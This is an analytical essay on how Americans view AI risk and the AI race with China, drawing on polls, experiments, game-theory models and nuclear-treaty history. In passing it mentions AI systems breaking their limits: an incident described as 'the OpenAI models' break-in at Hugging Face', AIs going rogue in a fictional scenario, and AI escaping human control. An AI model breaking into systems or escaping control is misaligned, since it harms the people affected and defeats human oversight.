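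The experiments give a rough idea of how much a warning could contribute. If concern follows a bell curve, the rise among liberals from 42 to 61 per cent is a shift of about 0.48 standard deviations (Φ⁻¹(0.61) − Φ⁻¹(0.42) = 0.28 + 0.20). That is more than twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines about existential risk, which raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by a little over 0.2 standard deviations minutes after people read them. Three years of repeated warnings might produce the larger shift, but only if the effects add up instead of fading, and this explanation would also have to account for why conservatives didn't move.

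## Does fear of a rival country make people want faster AI or stricter rules?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When reporters asked President Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he also expected winning to help with the risks.

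Amodei also fears that China will build powerful AI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it does. People who share this fear can still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

### One danger, two stories

A speaker can often describe the same danger as a national threat or a shared one. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage that does both, from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future. In it, officials worry that some AIs might go rogue but believe they must keep building more capable ones or "catastrophically lose to China". A few sentences later, the passage raises the question of whether both countries could halt research until they understood the danger better.

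Both narratives describe the same AI and the same risk. Stopping AI development looks like surrender when China is the enemy, but stopping together looks sensible when China faces the same danger as everyone else.

Securitisation theory describes what happens when people accept the first kind of story. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed it at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1990s and set it out with Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, most issues governments deal with are political, so people debate them and officials settle them under the normal rules. A leader can try to move an issue out of this category by declaring that it threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and requires emergency measures. Buzan and his colleagues call this a securitising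 move and describe it as taking politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

The audience that has to accept that a threat justifies extraordinary measures may be the public or a smaller group, such as legislators or generals. Audiences have accepted this for terrorism, which governments have used to justify mass surveillance and wars, but not for traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year and which people treat as a fact of life.

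Legislators who discuss testing AI models before release would normally argue about which models to test, who should test them and how long it should take. But if they believe that any delay could cost the country its survival, those details hardly matter, and the debate narrows to two options. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this has happened to American AI policy because companies and politicians have turned policy choices into "binary questions of national survival".

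AI may be unusually easy to present as a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that people accept abstract threats more readily when nothing in their own experience contradicts them. Few voters have any way to judge how good China's AI is.

The theory does not predict which emergency measures people will accept, which could include a crash programme to build AI or a ban on building it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, whose leaders describe AI threats in similar language but adopt different policies. Americans cite China as a reason to have fewer rules, but Chinese officials treat these threats as dangers to social stability and national development and respond with comprehensive state regulation.

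### Whose survival?

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, argued that how states respond to a shared danger depends on whose survival their leaders talk about. *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)* collects the abstracts of his work, including his dissertation on why states often fail to act against dangers to the whole species. He distinguished "national securitization", in which leaders try to protect their own state, from "humanity securitization", in which they try to protect everyone. No world government can speak for humanity, so the great powers determine which approach prevails. When national securitization prevails, Sears wrote, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger.

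He studied three cases: the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. Three cases cannot establish a general rule. Causation may also run the other way, since governments that already distrust each other will tell national stories and fail to cooperate whatever language they use.

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy aimed at the survival of humankind, and warned that policy focused on national security could make the danger worse. One reason is the security dilemma. When a state builds up its defences, its rivals can't be sure it isn't preparing to attack, so they build up theirs, and everyone ends up less safe.

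A policy of protecting humanity could also be abused. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Anyone who claims to speak for humanity can also claim emergency powers on its behalf, and the strongest states are best placed to do so.

The two stories also overlap. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that, with nuclear weapons, a state that ignores humanity's survival also undermines its own survival. A politician could make the same case about AI without asking anyone to care about foreigners, because a system that escapes human control in one country could kill people in every country.

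### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer traces the American story of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using the story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the military, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

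Officials adopted this narrative too. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but during 2021 and 2022 they came to worry about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

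President Trump also treated AI as a race with China, but he reversed much of Biden's policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI adviser David Sacks said the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Several of Trump's officials doubted that human-level AI was close. They thought winning meant getting the world to use American technology, which gave them a reason to sell chips abroad. Trump loosened Biden's restrictions on chip sales, though both administrations used fear of China to justify their policies.

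Lobbyists have also used fear of China to oppose safety laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

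The story of an AI race with China may be true even if some of the people who tell it profit from it. Some who believe in the race, including Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that powerful AI would bring such a large military advantage that democracies must not come second. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, argues on different grounds that the threat is real. He cites a report in which OpenAI, which benefits from the race story, said that actors in China had used its models to influence American arguments about AI. Influence operations show that China is willing to interfere, but they don't show that it is racing to build superintelligence.

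Critics of the "AI cold war" story rely mostly on China's published plans and spending. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. The country's latest five-year plan says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build general AI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A literature review by He and Heeks found critics who think the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

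Transformer is not a neutral source either. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race "almost entirely constructed", so the article and the paper are not independent evidence. Transformer's main funder also supported two of the organisations that, according to Transformer, shaped Biden's policy. But both sides could be partly right, because China could compete hard for markets and military uses without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence.

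### Faster at home, or safer?

Leaders who accept the story of an AI race with China can still disagree about how to respond. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a September 2025 conference where Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to get the world using American technology. Senator Ted Cruz used the race as an argument against regulation.

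| Policy | Why someone afraid of China might want it | Probable effect on AI development at home |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Rules slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on | Faster |
| Subsidies and military AI | China is spending heavily | Faster |
| Export controls | China needs American chips to catch up | Little direct effect |
| Security testing | The government must know what an enemy could do with a model | Slightly slower |
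| Government control over labs | Spies could steal a model, or a company could release one that helps an enemy | Slower, or much faster if the government starts its own crash programme |

Some advocates want both competition and controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out a national-security plan that combines military strength and American chip factories with export controls, protection against theft and safeguards against losing control of AI.

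President Trump opposes regulation, but his administration has also moved toward stricter rules. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary, gives national security agencies early access and does not let the government block a release. However, the government has also used export controls, a tool meant for foreign rivals, against an American company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced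 models, which returned on 1 July.

Calling a measure "national security" may not make it more popular. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models, while 72 per cent of each party supported mandatory safety testing. The two questions described different schemes, so the label may not explain the difference. The poll's widest partisan gap was on export controls, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported.

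### What people choose when they cannot have both

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, at least when pollsters ask about that alone. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent rated it 10. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a race the country must win.

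Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports less enthusiasm for American leadership in AI among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Of these, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. The first two groups total 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72 per cent, so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion but grouped the answers differently.

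When people rate several goals separately, leading in AI ranks well down the list. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September 2026 about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and rules. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China, 80 per cent said they would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. The group had no reason to want that result. However, the question didn't mention China, and a slowdown is easier to accept when people aren't thinking about a rival getting ahead.

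Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Most chose the rules, even if that might mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. The firm found a similar pattern among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when most also said they supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

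These answers don't contradict each other. If the RAND and Gallup figures describe the same public, the share of people who want both leadership and safety rules must be at least:

72 + 80 − 100 = 52 per cent

People who want both AI leadership and stricter rules can support both on a rating scale. A forced choice makes them pick one, and most pick stricter rules, so the poll doesn't count them as supporting leadership even though they may still want it. An official who quotes only RAND and a campaigner who quotes only Gallup can therefore both claim to speak for the majority.

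The forced choice is also weaker evidence than it seems of what people would sacrifice. Change Research described losing the lead as something that might happen, and a voter who thinks the chance is one in ten gives up very little by choosing rules. Many people also don't think the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

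Thinking that China is ahead doesn't seem to make people care more about leading. Women were more likely than men to say China was ahead (41 against 31 per cent) but less likely to say that leading was extremely or very important (36 against 50 per cent). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. These groups differ in many other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that news of falling behind makes people want to speed up.

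### Does the China argument change minds?

America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. Later in the survey, it asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and then asked for their preference again. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent, and support for fast development rose from 19 to 33 per cent.

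If opinions follow a bell curve, the fall is a shift of about 0.41 standard deviations (Φ⁻¹(0.66) − Φ⁻¹(0.50)), about twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk. If the figure is right, the threat of a rival country changes opinion more than the threat of extinction.

The measured change is probably too large, because this before-and-after survey also had no comparison group and participants heard only one side. A reminder of why people had wanted limits might have undone some of the change, just as objections reversed the effect of warnings in the AI Impacts poll. Even after hearing the argument, more people wanted limits than wanted speed.

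| How pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate the importance of American leadership (RAND, Pew Research Center) | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10; 43% said extremely or very important |
| Rate each goal separately (Ortutay and Sanders) | About 80% for human control, slightly under 50% for competing with China |
| Choose between safety rules and speed (Gallup) | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Choose between stricter rules and the lead over China (Swartz) | Most chose rules |
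| Choose again after considering a Chinese lead (America's New Majority Project) | 50% limits, 33% speed |

The margin for caution was widest when the question mentioned safety and a vague drawback, and narrowest after the survey had described a threatening enemy. Poll sponsors also have their own interests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll for a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. But its headline result agrees with that of the Gallup poll, whose sponsor had the opposite interest.

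Any 2026 poll also includes people who have already heard the argument about an AI race with China many times. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. If the argument has already persuaded everyone it can, repeating it in a survey will have little effect, and most people still support rules after years of hearing it.

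### Threats and foreign AI

*One Schema, Two Verdicts*, a project Edmund Cheng led in Hong Kong, used a randomised experiment to test how a threat from abroad affects people's feelings about AI. The researchers argue that techno-nationalism, the habit of treating technology as a contest between nations, can make people both reject foreign AI and support their own country's.

Researchers first analysed social media posts about a sanctioned hardware company from the users' own country, a famous foreign AI agent and an admired domestic one. Stories about the sanctioned company as a victim spread into posts about the foreign AI, while users described the domestic AI in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a pre-registered survey experiment, messages that signalled a technological threat then significantly lowered people's positive feelings toward the foreign system. Finally, the researchers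 described an identical AI model to different people as a product of their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and its supposed origin affected how people judged it.

The threat messages reduced warmth toward one foreign product, but the researchers measured feelings rather than support for a policy. Someone who distrusts a rival's AI might want to ban it, build a better one quickly, or require safety tests for every model. The first two seem more likely if people judge AI by where it comes from, because the tests would apply to domestic models too, but this is a guess.

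In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in AI but were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general views of China. If so, teaching voters more about AI would do little to reduce it.

Distrust of a rival country doesn't necessarily change what people do. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American app stores. A few months later, 38 per cent of RAND's respondents rated their concern about China leading in AI at 10 out of 10.

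None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear the same danger described as either a national threat or a shared one. Researchers could do this with a single incident, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, by telling some people that Chinese AI might do the same to America and others that any country's AI might do it to anyone. They would then need to ask separately about export controls, mandatory testing and the pace of development, because a single question about going faster or slower would not capture the views of someone who wants both to deny China chips and to test American models.

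## Do national-threat stories weaken support for international agreements on AI?

An agreement to limit AI requires each country to give something up, expecting others to do the same. Critics of the AI race story think it destroys that expectation. Transformer argues that the story is undermining international cooperation when the world most needs it. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao suggests this could happen because once people see AI as a race, anyone who proposes cooperation appears to be conceding an advantage.

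### A two-country game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for the country choosing. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, but a country that restrains alone gets the worst result. The right choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the other side will restrain:

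value of restraining = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or p ≥ ½. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side has reason to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will too.

If a politician persuades the public that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5. The expected value of racing becomes 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. That is always one point more than the 4p from restraint, so a country should race even if it is certain that its rival will not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both showed restraint.

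A national-threat story can also make restraint riskier without making winning more attractive. If people believe that falling behind China would be a disaster, the value of restraining alone might drop from 0 to −4. If racing alone is still worth 3, restraint is worthwhile only if p is at least five-sixths. A story about Chinese cheating lowers p. Inspections would help in both cases because they make the other side more likely to restrain. When racing alone is worth 5, however, greater trust doesn't make restraint worthwhile.

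A shared-threat story lowers the value of racing. Suppose any country that races is likely to lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone. Mutual restraint might then be worth 4, racing alone 1, and any outcome in which the rival races −3. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p more than racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice unless the rival is certain to race, in which case both choices are equally bad. People who believe this story need very little trust in China to support restraint.

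Countries can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races for ever. A cheat gains one point immediately (5 instead of 4) but loses three points in every later round (1 instead of 4). If there is a probability d of another round each time, cheating doesn't pay when:

3d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ ¼

That condition is easy to meet as long as each side can see what the other is doing and neither can win outright. People who believe in the dominance doctrine think one side can, because the first country to build superintelligence would win for good. This belief is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the claim that China is hostile, since the Americans and Soviets signed arms treaties during decades of hostility.

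### Do Americans trust China to keep an agreement?

Most national-threat stories do not weaken support for international agreements on AI. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, however, 74 per cent of Americans, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Only 4 per cent trusted it a great deal. Asking about the Communist Party rather than China may have drawn more hostile answers.

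People who distrust China do not necessarily support an AI race, as the same poll's results on limits showed. But distrust may weaken support for a treaty more than support for a domestic law, because a treaty works only if China complies.

Pollsters often ask about one country slowing down alone. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents in Politico's September poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk from AI. A treaty is supposed to keep a country that slows down from falling behind, so some people who reject a slowdown by America alone might accept one that also bound China, if they believed China would keep its word.

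Americans also support some kinds of cooperation with China more than others. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 54 per cent called China unfriendly or an enemy, yet 35 per cent wanted a closer relationship and only 15 per cent a more distant one. While 39 per cent thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, 10 per cent thought they should share AI research. A mutual promise not to do something dangerous would probably win more public support than a joint laboratory, because it doesn't require America to hand over its technology.

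### Do messages about China change support for cooperation?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the most direct test in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they first told every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some people to read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
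- The arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

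None of the articles, including the nationalist one, clearly changed support for cooperation. Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret because a percentage change in an agreement score depends on where the scale starts.

Americans weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Readers of the arms-race article were more likely to see a conflict, which may be why the article reduced their support for investment. GovAI recommends testing messages that explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

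The experiment is weaker evidence about the race story than it first appears. The comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only what the nationalist article added to that story. Each article also had a different speaker, and people's opinions of Musk may have mattered as much as the warning. The arms-race and common-humanity articles made the same claim about war, but only one of them had a clear effect, which could be due to the speaker or to chance. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had thought much about AI.

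Two recent trials, with 39 and 40 Americans, tested ways to increase support for international cooperation, and neither succeeded. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. In the second, participants imagined being president and deciding whether to order a pre-emptive military strike after China made an AI breakthrough.

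Support was already so high that neither exercise could have raised it much. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 to 6.1 to the statement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race. The statement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged more than 6. People might object to one country having sole control of almost anything, so this second figure doesn't show that they would support a specific treaty.

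The trials had only about 20 people in each group, so they can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Ninety per cent of conservatives but only 20 per cent of liberals ordered the strike, though the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. These percentages come from a handful of people, but they suggest that someone can favour a joint project in general and still choose force in an emergency.

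A pilot with 42 people used the same imagined crisis but measured expectations of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of the participants read about the crisis, and then everyone estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next hundred years.

| Event | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
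| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read about the crisis, and a combined test gave P = 0.04. Perhaps imagining how badly things could go makes cooperation seem more necessary and so more likely. But participants were forecasting what governments would do, not saying what they wanted. They also came from an online group whose members were already well informed about AI. Of those who read about the crisis, 38 per cent ordered the strike.

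### Which international rules do people prefer?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports by far the largest experiment on this subject. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, so if they chose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must have attracted them.

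Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in their aim (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international rules? |
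|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

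Across all seven countries, people chose safety-focused proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-focused ones, but they chose proposals for international rules only about three points more often than those for national rules. They also chose whichever proposal came first on the page almost 12 points more often than the other. The random design keeps this order effect from distorting the results, but the comparison shows how mild a three-point preference is.

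The two countries at the centre of the race story were the only ones that did not prefer international rules. This is consistent with the story weakening support for agreements. But leading powers also have more to lose from shared rules, whatever stories their politicians tell, and Lundgren and Tallberg point to similar patterns in trade and environmental policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participants read a message about a rival.

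People preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace. We would expect the opposite if thinking about foreign enemies simply made people reject cooperation. Perhaps they see that one army's use of AI endangers other countries, while staff-management software mostly affects a company's own workers.

Fear of AI seems to affect what people want rules to do more than who should make them. Participants who saw AI as a serious risk favored safety over innovation much more strongly, but perceived risk had less effect on whether they preferred international rules. The preference for international rules was stronger among people who already thought their country should work with others, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. A campaign that makes people more afraid of AI may therefore increase support for safety laws more than support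 for a treaty.

None of the proposals mentioned China, inspections or what would happen to a country that cheated. Those details could matter a great deal to people who doubt that a rival will comply.

### Can people fear China and still want shared control?

The RAND survey that found strong support for American leadership in AI also asked its 2,000 respondents whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Of those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

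Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans are open to cooperative control despite their fear of a Chinese lead. But a public-private partnership could consist entirely of American agencies and companies, so only the multinational answer is clear evidence of support for international control.

They also estimated how people's views of China related to their choices, holding age, income, sex and attitudes to monitoring and American leadership constant. Compared with someone alike in these respects, a person who is five points more worried about China on the ten-point scale has about twice the odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" (e^(0.135 × 5) ≈ 1.96). The more worried person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership are about a fifth lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

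People who worry more about China are therefore more likely to prefer American control, but the survey doesn't show that this worry turns them against multinational control. Sargent and colleagues suggest that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept non-American institutions, but a survey without random assignment can't test that.

### What Chinese students think

Few public surveys show what people in China think about cooperation. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two leading universities, in April 2024. About 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 per cent agreed.

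These students were not especially afraid of AI. Only 17 per cent agreed that it could threaten the human race, and 80 per cent thought it would do more good than harm. A six-month worldwide pause was opposed by 43 per cent and supported by 35 per cent. They ranked AI below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of extinction. People can evidently see a need for cooperation without believing a catastrophe narrative.

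The students said whether they thought cooperation was necessary, not whether they would accept the compromises it required. Their answers matched government policy, and they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have given the answer that felt safest. Students at two elite universities may also think differently from the Chinese public, which preferred national rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

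### Lessons from climate treaties

Research on climate agreements gives some idea of how much voters care whether other countries do their share. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in France, Germany, Britain and the United States that people were more willing to support a climate agreement when more countries took part, and less willing when it cost more. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little enthusiasm, in the United States and 25 other countries, for the idea that a country should cut its emissions only if others did. They found more support for economic sanctions against polluters, especially those breaking a treaty.

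If voters think about AI the same way, a treaty with many members and clear penalties would be easier to defend than a simple exchange of promises. But many people fear that a rival that races ahead on AI will gain the power to dominate them, and a country doesn't gain that power by burning more coal than its neighbours. Neither study tested a nationalist message, so they show what makes agreements attractive but not how much a national-threat story weakens support for them.

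### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The closest historical comparison is the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when Americans heard a catastrophe narrative and a national-threat story at the same time. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held referendums on it that year. President Reagan opposed a freeze and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution two months later.

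The nuclear freeze was popular even though Americans feared a powerful Soviet Union, perhaps because it would have applied equally to both sides and included verification. In the game above, it gave Americans a way to raise p without having to trust the Soviets.

But the Senate rejected the freeze resolution, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other issues, as most Americans who want AI regulation do now.

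In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the surrounding towns. Surveys found that it changed opinions about arms policy very little, perhaps partly because most viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible and the film recommended no remedy. It may have affected President Reagan more. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

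In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other. The film and the protests may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but we can't say how much, because he also had a new Soviet leader to negotiate with. The case does show that a president who had described his rival as evil could still sign an agreement and win the Senate's approval, once he could tell the public that inspectors would check compliance.

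Nuclear treaties were also easier to verify than an AI treaty would be, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data centre is computing. If voters doubt that anyone could detect cheating, inspections may not reassure them about AI as they did about missiles.

### How far do voters constrain negotiators?

In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. To stop a treaty, a national-threat story would only have to persuade voters in those senators' states. But presidents can make less formal agreements without the Senate, and Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made several in 2026.

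- **May, Beijing.** Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, reports that the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", one of the summit's few concrete results.
- **September, Washington.** Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they agreed to create a way of communicating about AI-related incidents, with a meeting on AI to follow in November.
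- **November, Shenzhen.** BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

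Widespread distrust of China did not prevent any of these agreements, but they require little of either side, and voters may have barely noticed them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. An agreement to pause development would test public trust much more, because each side would have more to gain by cheating.

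China's leaders face no comparable constraint from voters. Wang argues that the Chinese debate about AI is quiet because the government controls it, not because the public has consented to its policy. If so, polls of Chinese people are of little use for predicting what Beijing will sign. American negotiators, by contrast, could use public scepticism as leverage by telling Beijing that voters at home would accept only an agreement with inspections.

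Officials' own beliefs may matter more than public opinion. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the European Union, each of which they say has a national story about its identity and the government's role in technology. They argue that these stories lead to conflicting policies, which create tensions between pairs of governments and make wider agreements harder. The paper is a review rather than an experiment, so it can't show how much the stories contribute beyond the economic and military interests that often favor the same policies.

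American policy already departs from what most Americans say they want. Of the approaches Lundgren and Tallberg compared, the American one, which emphasises innovation and industry leadership, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in September 2026. Because voters give AI low priority, a president can ignore their views on a treaty as freely as on domestic rules.

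The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that Washington now wavers between two incompatible stories about AI, one of a shared danger and the other of a race. Its example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The project considers it incoherent to seek China's cooperation on this while trying to deny China advanced chips.

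The two positions can be consistent, though. In the game, a country may want both sides to show restraint and still want to limit its losses if the other side races. Chip controls could limit those losses and give America something to trade in negotiations. They could equally convince China that America intends to race whatever it promises, which would lower China's estimate of p. The policy makes sense only if the controls protect America more than they damage trust.

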